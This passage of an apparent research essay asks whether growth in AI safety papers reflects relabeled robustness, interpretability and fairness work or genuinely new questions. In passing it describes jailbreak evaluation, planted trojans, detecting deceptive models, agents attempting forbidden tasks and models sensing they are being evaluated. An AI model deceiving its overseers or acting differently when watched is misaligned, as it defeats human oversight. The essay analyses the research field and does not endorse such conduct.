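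The post also lists weaknesses in existing research, including that most of the field studies particular changes to images and ignores more important attacks, and that little knowledge seems to pass between work on images and work on text. It gives adversarial robustness the top rating for importance but the lowest for neglectedness, because so many people already work on it.

Others count robustness as AI safety because they reject the focus on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that adversarial robustness was a substantial part of AI safety research. They argue that a narrow definition excludes people who care about safety for other reasons. But their review can't settle what the field includes, because they searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept only papers whose stated motivation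 included a clear need for safe AI, but an author could meet that requirement by writing a new introduction.

The case for including robustness depends on whether its methods help with the systems people worry about. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues that they often do, and matches individual causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems to show which methods could carry over. But Gilmer and colleagues reported that defenses against small changes to images didn't reliably work even against other attacks on images. A donor who wants to fund additional safety research therefore has good reason to exclude another standard classifier defense. There is less reason to exclude research on unfamiliar attacks or on the models that score an agent's behavior, even if the researchers started out in image recognition.

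### What changed with language models

Much of the field has since moved from classifiers to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this has made its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their comparison of classifier attacks with jailbreaks can be put into the same form as Marlow's papers:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a small change make the model mislabel an image? | Can any input get the model to produce harmful content? |
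| Attacker | Changes pixels within a fixed limit | Can write anything and, in some studies, retrain the model or remove parts of it |
| Success measure | Share of images that the model gets wrong | A judgment of whether the output is harmful, often by another language model |
| Evidence | Strong automated attacks on models that researchers can inspect | Often attacks devised by people, on commercial models that may change without notice |

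The limit on how much an attacker could change the input disappeared because researchers began testing for a different kind of failure. If an attacker replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so researchers needed a limit to ensure that the original label was still correct. But if a model should never give out certain instructions, giving them out is a failure whatever the attacker wrote.

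Scoring also became a matter of judgment. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. A defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through everything the judge misses. Some successful attacks are meaningless, such as when a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

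Much of the earlier work carried over. Developers still train models on known attacks, and researchers still use a model's own calculations to guide their search for new ones. This search works less well on text, as earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others found, because an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can brighten a pixel slightly. Rando and colleagues reported that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Defenses are also still overrated, and later tests showed that several language model defenses were weaker than their developers had reported. Some of the same researchers are involved too, including Carlini, who helped write the 2019 guide to evaluation, the 2021 safety agenda and Rando and colleagues' critique.

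*Position* argues from selected case studies and doesn't measure how many papers changed in each way. Still, the changes it describes go well beyond vocabulary. The new work also comes closer to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for, because real users try to get forbidden content out of chatbots and can type whatever they want. But these changes also make it harder for researchers to tell whether a defense works.

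Research on language models doesn't always address a new question, though, and a jailbreak study may be about safety without being about alignment in the strict sense. In Hendrycks's scheme, robustness covers dangers from outside the model, such as malicious users, while alignment covers models that pursue the wrong goals.

### A rule that depends on the model

In their count of safety papers, Silva and Oduro classify robustness work on narrow vision models as reliability and robustness work on language models or agents as safety. This split affects a large part of their total. Of their 2,182 safety papers, 127 are mainly about adversarial robustness and 422 about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), which together make up a quarter of the papers.

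The rule would treat Marlow's possible papers like this:

| Paper | Class under the rule | New question for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack on a classifier, stop-sign framing | Reliability | No |
| Pixel attack on a classifier, alignment framing | Reliability | No |
| Similar attack on a language model | Safety | No |
| Tests of whether agents do forbidden tasks | Safety | Yes |

The rule helps here, because a new introduction alone shouldn't turn a classifier paper into safety research. But if Marlow changes only the model she studies, her work appears to count as safety research. The second stage, which drops papers that treat safety as a side issue, might exclude her paper, but she could avoid that by also rewriting her abstract.

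There is a reasonable case for the rule. People use language models for a much wider range of tasks than image classifiers, and capable agents can do more damage, so the same experiment may be more informative about safety when run on these systems. The rule works well for a funder who wants to know how much research concerns such systems, but not for finding out how many researchers changed direction.

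Suppose 100 robustness researchers each publish one paper a year. Five of them study language models in 2021, and 60 do by 2025. Of the 55 who switched, 20 also began to ask a new research question. If all their papers pass the second stage, the rule counts 55 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2021, but 35 of those come from researchers who changed only the type of model they study. Counting all robustness research as safety would remove this false growth, but it would also hide the 20 researchers who redirected their work, because they would have counted as safety researchers from the start. Only a separate score for the research question would identify them.

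## Interpretability: new methods or new names?

Robustness researchers kept an experiment but changed their stated reasons for it, whereas interpretability researchers argue more about the names of their methods. Since 2020, many interpretability researchers who worry about advanced AI have called their work "mechanistic interpretability". Critics say they renamed techniques that others had used for years. Some established researchers have also adopted the name for work much like their earlier work.

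### What Olah meant by "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts that began in March 2020. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. Researchers had begun to doubt these maps, and Olah wanted to set his work apart. He and his colleagues tried to reconstruct the algorithm a network had learned, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A saliency map might show that a classifier relied on the pixels around a car's wheels. Olah wanted to explain how some parts of the network detect wheels and how later parts combine wheels and windows to recognize a car.

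The word soon came to mean other things. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, separate four uses of it. They disagree about, for example, a study that looks for grammatical information in a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text) without changing them:

| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does it cover the grammar study? |
|---|---|---|
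| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew up around Olah's approach | Only if members of that community did it |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes |

In its narrow cultural use, the word identifies the authors and says nothing about their experiments.

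Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the history of two communities. Language researchers had been analyzing the insides of neural networks since at least 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop for it, BlackboxNLP. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, but when the researchers around him turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, because they thought advanced AI might threaten human existence. They mostly published on blogs and forums, which many language researchers didn't read.

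It became hard to say what set the newcomers' methods apart. Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as a mechanistic technique, but he did not class the paper he credited with it as mechanistic work. The newcomers have since adopted methods related to the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to move away from.

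The name then spread back to the language researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities in the effective altruism movement had given millions for mechanistic interpretability, and write, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They say many language researchers began to use the term to show that they were taking part in the discussion.

That sounds like relabeling, and the motive is consistent with it. But Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older tradition, base their history on papers and public posts, and they don't count how many people adopted the word without changing their experiments. An analyst could estimate that number by applying the before-and-after comparison to researchers who published at BlackboxNLP before 2020.

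Calling a paper "mechanistic" doesn't necessarily mean claiming that it is safety research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately also uses the word for earlier and parallel work in language processing and computer vision. A labeler who treats "mechanistic" as a safety keyword will therefore count some papers whose authors never claimed to be working on safety.

### Casper's charge of reinvention

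Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, made the opposite complaint in *EIS V* (2023), part of a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that safety-oriented researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects without reading much of the literature. A survey he had helped write covered interpretability methods in 21 subsections, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four.

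His best-documented example concerns neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic" and suggested that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, an idea they called "superposition". Casper pointed out that machine learning researchers had studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, and that a 2016 paper had already used "polysemous" and "superposition" for words with several meanings. He acknowledged that by 2022 the safety researchers were discussing earlier work much more thoroughly. But he thought the separate vocabularies had by then kept apart two groups working on the same problem.

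Some of Casper's other examples are less convincing. He argued that finding an algorithm inside a network is a form of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which computer scientists had long found hard to scale up. One reader replied that the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that calling it "reinventing" or "renaming" was much too strong. Casper also wrote that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a behavior that an attacker plants in a model and triggers with a particular cue. Another reader objected that a deceptive model need not behave very differently when it is deceiving someone, and that what counts as deception depends partly on how the model reasons. The two problems therefore differ, even if some of the same tools would help with both.

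A third reader thought reframing old ideas was valuable in itself. Casper, posting as scasper, replied that it could be, but that he saw no benefit in the case of superposition. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* defends a separate vocabulary more forcefully, arguing that alignment concepts such as situational awareness turned out to describe language models better than mainstream machine learning's terms. But that argument is about ideas of how AI systems behave, not the tools for looking inside them.

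Lee Sharkey, a prominent insider who helped bring sparse autoencoders into mechanistic interpretability, largely agrees with Casper about the tools. He writes in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field inherited "almost every concept, method and standard" from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older school of research on neural networks. Neuroscientists used the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons with several unrelated responses, perhaps as early as 1998. The two sides have also started to work together. Casper, Nanda and Sharkey all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

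A shared ancestry doesn't show that later researchers added nothing. That has to be checked for each method.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. In the simplest kind, if h₁ to hₙ are the activations, the probe learns weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, and computes:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

From 2016 on, language researchers trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as parts of speech. A high score from a probe means the property is probably present. If a probe succeeded, the researchers concluded that the model's activations contained the information, though the model might not use it.

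Safety researchers train probes to detect things such as whether a statement is true. A 2022 paper by Collin Burns and others introduced "contrast-consistent search", which uses pairs of statements that can't both be true. It trains a probe, without labels, to give each statement a probability of being true, so that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and one is much higher than the other. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name, and complained that the paper didn't discuss the existing literature on probes, which included work on training them without labels.

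Both groups therefore use largely the same method, but their questions can differ a great deal. Suppose a language researcher trained probes in 2018 to find out whether a model distinguishes singular from plural, and in 2025 trains the same kind of probe to find out whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Her code might hardly change, but she has redirected her research, because results on plurals could not answer the new question. She would have relabeled it if she still studied plurals and mentioned deceptive AI only in her introduction.

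The standard of evidence has often stayed the same too, including its weaknesses. By 2019, critics had shown that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. This suggested the probes were learning the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the model. Language researchers responded with control experiments and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that recent linear probes are open to many of the same criticisms, above all that they don't show what causes the model's behavior.

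### Intervening on activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its activations. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs, such as "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is". They save the activations from the second run, then repeat the first run with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part of the model probably carries information about the country.

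Nanda's guide credited this technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Language researchers were testing the effects of changing individual neurons even earlier. A reader of Casper's post noted a similar overlap between causal scrubbing and causal abstraction. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method from the safety community, tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct. Atticus Geiger and others had been publishing since 2020 on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model faithfully summarizes the causes and effects inside a complicated one.

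The later work went further in at least one respect. Earlier researchers had mostly described what individual attention heads do (a head is a component that moves information between positions in a text). In 2022, researchers at Anthropic explained how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given "A B A B A", some heads, which they called induction heads, help the model find an earlier A and copy what came after it, so the model predicts B. How several parts jointly carry out an algorithm is a different question from where information is stored. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the discovery of induction heads excited the older community too.

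Better experiments have since shown that a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how a model normally produces its answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample from 2024 in which a patch changed the model's answer through a route that the model didn't normally use. One component of the patch was correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was ordinarily inactive.

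### Sparse autoencoders

If networks store more concepts than they have neurons, researchers need something other than single neurons to study. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector **x** as a weighted sum of directions **d**₁ to **d**ₘ, which researchers hope correspond to concepts:

**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

There are many more directions than neurons, but only a few of the weights should be above zero for any one input. The standard training objective is to minimize the average over many activations of:

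‖**x** − (z₁**d**₁ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose **x** is (1, 1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce it with a weight of 1 each, for a total weight of 2. The single direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces it with a weight of about 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

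Sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s, can use exactly the same objective. The main difference is in how the two methods find the weights. Classical dictionary learning solves a separate optimization problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder has a trained encoder, usually a single layer, that computes all the weights in one step:

**z** = f(W**x** + **b**)

Here f is a simple function that sets many of the weights to zero. Using f is much faster than solving each problem separately, but it can give worse weights. Sharkey says sparse dictionary learning was already well known when he and others applied it to superposition in 2022 and 2023. Language researchers had also published interpretable sparse representations of words and sentences by 2018.

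The later work is on a far larger scale and has a different goal. The language researchers of 2018 mostly wanted readable representations of text. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for the concepts that a large model uses in its own processing, and have applied them to models as big as GPT-4. The penalty in the earlier method makes even the useful weights too small, so some newer versions instead keep the largest few weights and set the rest to zero.

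The evidence that the directions are real concepts is weaker than the early results suggested. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. All four reproduced 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

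Korznikov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on real language models with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few directions (0.69 and 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 and 0.72). One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free for learning (1 − 0.8²). Even so, the standard tests are clearly weak evidence that the learned directions are the right ones.

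Anyone who remembered the probing debates would have expected to need this kind of check. This supports the practical part of Casper's complaint, that researchers who cut themselves off from an older literature may have to relearn its lessons.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

To steer a model with a sparse autoencoder, researchers raise or lower the weight on one direction. If they keep the reconstruction error as it was, changing weight j from zⱼ to zⱼ′ turns the activation **x** into:

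**x**′ = **x** + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)**d**ⱼ

These methods add a multiple of one vector to the activation. A simpler method also adds a vector, but finds it by taking the difference between the average activations for texts with and without some property. Comparing the two mostly tests which method finds the better vector.

Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, on which the simple difference scored 84.5 and the sparse autoencoder version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers of the model, so the gap may not be entirely due to the autoencoder. On AxBench, an earlier benchmark, sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines, and asking the model in a prompt worked best.

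*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the AxBench result. Jørgensen and Hansen treat a sparse autoencoder as a large set of probes with unknown labels, and they matched its directions to tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the matched directions came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still trailed prompting. They think the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Their own method also had advantages, because they used labeled data, kept only the 50 best matches after filtering, and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. The result shows that sparse autoencoders contain better directions than AxBench used, but finding them took labels that the original method was supposed to do without.

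Results on classifying text are similar. A 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni and others found that sparse autoencoders offered little advantage over ordinary probes across 113 datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested an improved sparse autoencoder on the same datasets and found only marginal gains over earlier ones, although the new type had clearly beaten them on another benchmark. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, recommend a well-tuned probe for anyone who already knows what they are looking for. They see a better case for sparse autoencoders when researchers want to discover concepts they hadn't thought to look for, a use that comparisons with a known target don't test.

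In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda of Google DeepMind said that he had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely and now saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he described his team's move toward problems that it could test on today's models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being evaluated, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says that its new scope includes much work that isn't mechanistic interpretability. The team recommends "method minimalism", which means first trying prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only if these fail.

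### Old methods can be useful, and new ones useless

Nanda's team now prefers some older and simpler methods, but it uses them on questions that are more directly about safety than before. An analyst who scored only the methods, and not the research questions, might conclude that the team had moved back toward ordinary machine learning.

Poor benchmark results don't support Casper's charge either. They show how useful a method is compared with the best available alternative, and a new technique can still lose to a probe from 2016. A renamed technique can also work very well, so judging novelty requires comparing a method with earlier papers. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends the field's usefulness in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by listing cases where interpretability led to better models. In the earliest, from 2013, researchers used a new way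 of visualizing a network to design a leading image classifier. They did this seven years before anyone called such work mechanistic, and they aimed to improve performance rather than safety.

### How the scope rule changes the count

Searches of arXiv for terms covering mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing found about 34 papers from 2020, 69 from 2021 and 657 from 2025, a nineteenfold increase since 2020. The searches left out the word "interpretability" on its own because it matched papers from all over machine learning. The narrower terms reduce that problem but can miss older work that used the same methods under other names. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" only in 2020, so an earlier study of attention heads might not match. If the same researchers later adopted the term for similar experiments, the count would rise even though their work hadn't changed.

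The number of interpretability papers in Silva and Oduro's set of safety papers grew roughly 22-fold, from about 19 in 2020 to about 423 in 2025. Interpretability's share of the set fell from 56% to 33% only because other kinds of safety research grew even faster.

Their rule also differs from a keyword search in what it lets in. Silva and Oduro classify explanations of narrow or deployed models as reliability research, but they count general insight into how models represent information or reason as safety, even if it comes from toy models. Here is how four papers would probably fare:

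| Paper | Keyword search | Silva and Oduro's rule |
|---|---|---|
| How attention heads track grammar, with no mention of safety | Missed | Safety |
| The same experiments, presented as "mechanistic interpretability" | Found | Safety |
| Why a bank's model rejected a loan | Missed | Reliability |
| Steering a model so that it doesn't notice it is being tested | Missed | Safety |

The search is sensitive to relabeling, because a new name is enough to get the grammar paper counted. Silva and Oduro's rule is much less sensitive to it, but it also counts research that people may have done purely out of interest in language. This rule is also broader than their rule for robustness, which leaves out work on small image classifiers. Some of the difference between the two fields' apparent contributions to safety therefore comes from the difference between the rules.

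## Fairness research: did it move into safety?

A hypothetical fairness researcher, Ruth Calder, publishes a paper in 2020 about a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. She measures how often it turns down reliable borrowers and compares the rates for Black and white applicants. If she makes the same comparison on a bigger model in 2025 and introduces it as a study of "value alignment", she has relabeled her research. She would have redirected it if she had instead tested whether a language model agent, told to ignore race, discriminates when it has reason to think nobody is checking.

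If many fairness researchers had done what Calder did, more safety papers would compare how models treat different groups, and more papers about discrimination would call it a safety problem. Research labeled as ethics would also shrink, unless newcomers replaced the people who left. There is little sign of these changes, although most of the evidence comes from studies designed to measure something else.

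### Ethics kept its share while safety grew

In Silva and Oduro's count of papers at ten conferences, safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size, the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. Fairness made up about 40% of them throughout, so the number of fairness papers probably rose from around 130 a year to nearly 500. But at the machine learning and language conferences, where almost all safety papers appear, the ethics share fell to 4.2% by 2025, so some relabeling is possible.

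Silva and Oduro classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for example in a test of guardrails. If Calder changed only her introduction, her paper would probably stay in the ethics class, so the ethics total could hold steady even if hundreds of people had relabeled their work this way.

The same rule keeps ethics vocabulary out of the safety class. Only 8.8% of the 2,182 safety papers used it, but many papers that would have used it had already gone to ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the class label. One is how often safety papers mention race (8 of 2,182, six of them only in describing a dataset). That measure still depends on the rule indirectly, because it covers only papers that the rule let into the safety class. The other two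 hold up better:

| Measure | What widespread relabeling would produce | Result | Does it depend on the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers as a share of all papers | A fall, unless newcomers make up for it | 5–7% throughout | Yes |
| Safety papers that use ethics vocabulary | A large share | 8.8% | Yes |
| Safety papers that mention race | A large share | 8 of 2,182 | Indirectly |
| Race-focused papers that describe the harm in safety terms | A large share | 3 of 254 | No |
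| Race-focused papers at the three ethics conferences | A small share | 139 of 254 | No |

The 3 in 254 result is the most informative, because the model recorded each abstract's vocabulary for racial harm separately from its class. If authors had been presenting research on racism as safety research, this measure should have detected it. But it covers only part of fairness research, since many of the collection's 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination concern gender, disability or fairness in general. It also leaves out any race-focused papers that the initial screen classed as reliability or ordinary machine learning.

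Some fairness research was not labeled as safety even though the label would have fit. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that safety measures, such as toxicity filters and alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. These papers presented the harm as an ethics problem rather than a failure of safety research.

A search for relabeled fairness papers could start with the papers that the two large classification studies labeled differently. Of the papers in both collections, Roytburg and Miller classified about 180 as safety that Silva and Oduro classified as ethics, and about 100 the other way around. These roughly 280 papers are 7% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety or ethics (excluding explainability), and few enough for one person to read.

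### Shared methods

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of the two fields more closely. They collected 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of research groups. One of them read each paper's title and abstract and assigned up to three categories for the risks and the remedies the paper discussed.

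They found that the two fields' methods overlap a good deal. Researchers in both try to learn people's values and preferences, explain what models do and audit systems for problems. Ethics researchers have also used autoencoders to study bias in models' internal representations. But the safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias, and almost none used participatory methods, in which the people affected help to design or judge a system. If fairness researchers had moved into safety and kept running the same experiments, those methods should have appeared in the safety papers.

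One of their results is compatible with relabeling. Over the years, the embeddings of safety abstracts moved closer to the average ethics abstract. An influx of fairness papers could cause that, but so could safety researchers taking up social questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike. Their collection also wouldn't count Calder's papers as safety if she kept publishing at an ethics conference, since they treated every paper there as ethics.

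### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller also classified the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection by pooling the keywords from each author's papers. Authors who matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety (27%), those who matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics (22%), and the remaining 51% as mixed. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group.

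It seems odd that collaboration could be so segregated when half the authors have mixed records. The explanation is probably that the 83.1% leaves the mixed authors out. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 links between the two fields, that implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

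(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly without a third group, so the calculation must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one of the two groups. If it dropped them, the 83.1% describes collaboration among just under half of the authors. The separation between those authors is still real, since only about half of their links would stay within a group if they chose co-authors without regard to field.

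Picking papers at random would also produce many mixed authors, so the 51% is less surprising than it looks. Of all the papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords and 45.9% only ethics keywords. If each author had two papers picked at random, both would be of the same pure kind 41% of the time (0.446² + 0.459²), and the other 59% of authors would be mixed. The real figure is lower, even though some authors had many more than two papers, which makes mixing more likely. A single word can also make an author mixed. "Transparency" is on the ethics list, so an author with ten papers on jailbreaks counts as mixed if one abstract mentions it.

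Neither figure shows whether researchers relabeled their work. The keyword records combine all six years, so Calder would count as mixed whether she relabeled her work, redirected it or had always worked on both subjects. Keywords also don't show whether her experiments changed. If her usual co-authors adopted the new vocabulary with her, the collaboration figure would still count them as working within their own group.

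### Stable totals can hide people who switch

Suppose 100 researchers published fairness papers in 2020. By 2025, 30 of them call the same work safety instead, and 30 new doctoral students have started publishing on fairness. The number of fairness researchers is still 100, so the total doesn't show the relabeling. Real turnover could hide even more relabeling, since the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and many of the authors in 2025 must have been new.

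To find the 30, an analyst would list everyone who published on fairness in, say, 2020–2022 and look up what each of them published in 2024 and 2025. Some will have stayed in fairness, some will have stopped publishing, and some will have started to write about safety. She would compare the last group's earlier experiments with their new ones. Fairness experiments are relatively easy to recognize because their results are usually broken down by groups of people. An author whose safety papers still consist of such comparisons probably relabeled the work, while one whose papers test whether models deceive their supervisors redirected it. Roytburg and Miller's data should be enough to draw up the list, though not to compare the experiments.

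### Is fairness alignment work?

Calder could object that her relabeling was a correction, because fairness research was always alignment research. Her best argument is that aligning a system requires deciding whose values it should serve. Roytburg and Miller describe this as the central question of the ethics tradition, in which researchers ask whose interests an objective represents before asking how to make a machine follow it. Her argument is hard to dismiss for preference training. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers come from one country, developers can match the ratings perfectly and still produce a chatbot that serves people elsewhere badly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that learning human values was perhaps the most striking overlap between the fields.

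Harding and Kirk-Giannini define *safety* broadly enough to include bias research. They point out that the field's boundary influences which researchers work together, whom the public regards as experts and who is heard when governments discuss AI. Their definition doesn't make bias research part of alignment, which is a narrower category.

Others argue that fairness and alignment research deal with different harms and different systems. Fairness researchers mostly study systems that already make decisions about people, whereas alignment researchers worry about more capable systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them. A loan model can treat Black applicants unfairly without having any goals or resisting correction. The usual definition of alignment also leaves out deliberate discrimination, which fairness researchers care about. If a bank wants a model that discriminates and gets one,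 the model does what its designers intended but is still unfair.

The fields also rely on different evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 10.5% of ethics papers included studies of people, compared with 1.1% of safety papers. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint among engineers that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model.

Much of the public argument is about priorities. Silva and Oduro quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Critics reply that the focus on extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming. But someone could accept Hinton's ranking and still regard bias as a smaller alignment problem, so the ranking doesn't settle what counts as alignment.

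Not everyone who studies racial harm wants to join the safety field. Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers' idea of catastrophe wrongly excludes harm to Black people, but they warn against absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

Each side is right about some papers. If Calder studied how a chatbot's behavior depends on who rates its answers, "value alignment" would describe her experiment well. The term poorly describes a comparison of loan rejections, where nobody varied or measured whose values the model had learned.

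Official bodies sometimes separate fairness from safety themselves. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would no longer focus on issues such as bias and disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Fairness researchers who hoped for the institute's support then had less to gain from calling bias a safety problem.

### US pressure to drop the words

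Since 2025, researchers in the United States have been under pressure to stop using fairness vocabulary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works with outside scientists through a consortium attached to its AI Safety Institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, says that a new agreement for these scientists removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Because the agreement removed both safety and fairness, Calder would have had no reason to swap one word for the other.

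In 2026 the consortium also dropped "safety" from its name. NIST said the change reflected expanded goals, including AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). Some of the old subjects remain. The task groups listed by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) include one on bias effects and the limitations of generative AI, and NIST says it is restarting an earlier group on chemical and biological security. Readers can't tell from the titles alone how much of the work is the same.

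In early 2025, news reports said that two other agencies, the National Science Foundation and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were checking documents against lists of flagged terms. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, used a published compilation of 197 such terms to study economists. The compilation includes "bias" and "equity", which fairness researchers can hardly avoid. Researchers didn't automatically lose grants for using a flagged word, but the lists were widely publicized.

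Rohner and colleagues analyzed 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026, comparing US universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less. They used a language model to check whether each flagged word in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment, since "equity" can also mean company shares. After the lists appeared, the share of papers with such words fell about 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others (p = 0.052). The drop wasn't limited to papers that acknowledged federal funding, so they think self-censorship explains it better than canceled grants.

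They then asked whether economists had changed their topics or only their words. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, and half from papers that only touched on these subjects. Neither half was statistically significant on its own. The split also doesn't answer the question, because a paper that still asked about gender but avoided every flagged word would look like a gender paper that had disappeared.

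As a check, Rohner and colleagues had the model judge each abstract's topic without using the list of flagged words. This made little difference for gender and race, since 85% of papers on those topics had used a flagged word. Only 25% of environment papers had used one, and for that topic the two measures diverged, as would happen if some economists kept the topic but dropped the words. However, that comparison rests on few papers. When they followed individual authors and classified each by the author's own university, the overall drop was only 1.2 points and not significant.

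### Grants that lost their words but kept their money

The NIH gave biomedical researchers a more direct reason to change their wording. In March 2025 it told staff to review grants for language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). If a project used this language but didn't support DEI activities, staff were to request a new version without it. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the public summaries of the same projects before and after.

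Of 5,461 continuing projects whose summaries had contained terms that NIH later put on a screening list, 39.7% had none of those terms in their summaries a year later, compared with 0.08% the year before. The edits also changed NIH's statistics, because the agency uses software to sort projects into spending categories by their text. In the minority health research category, 99.4% of continuing projects with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, but only 15.7% did if their summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although these projects kept their funding.

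The edits often changed more than the wording. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name. In 49 of them, the edit changed the stated aims or other research content concerning that group, and in 20 it changed only the wording.

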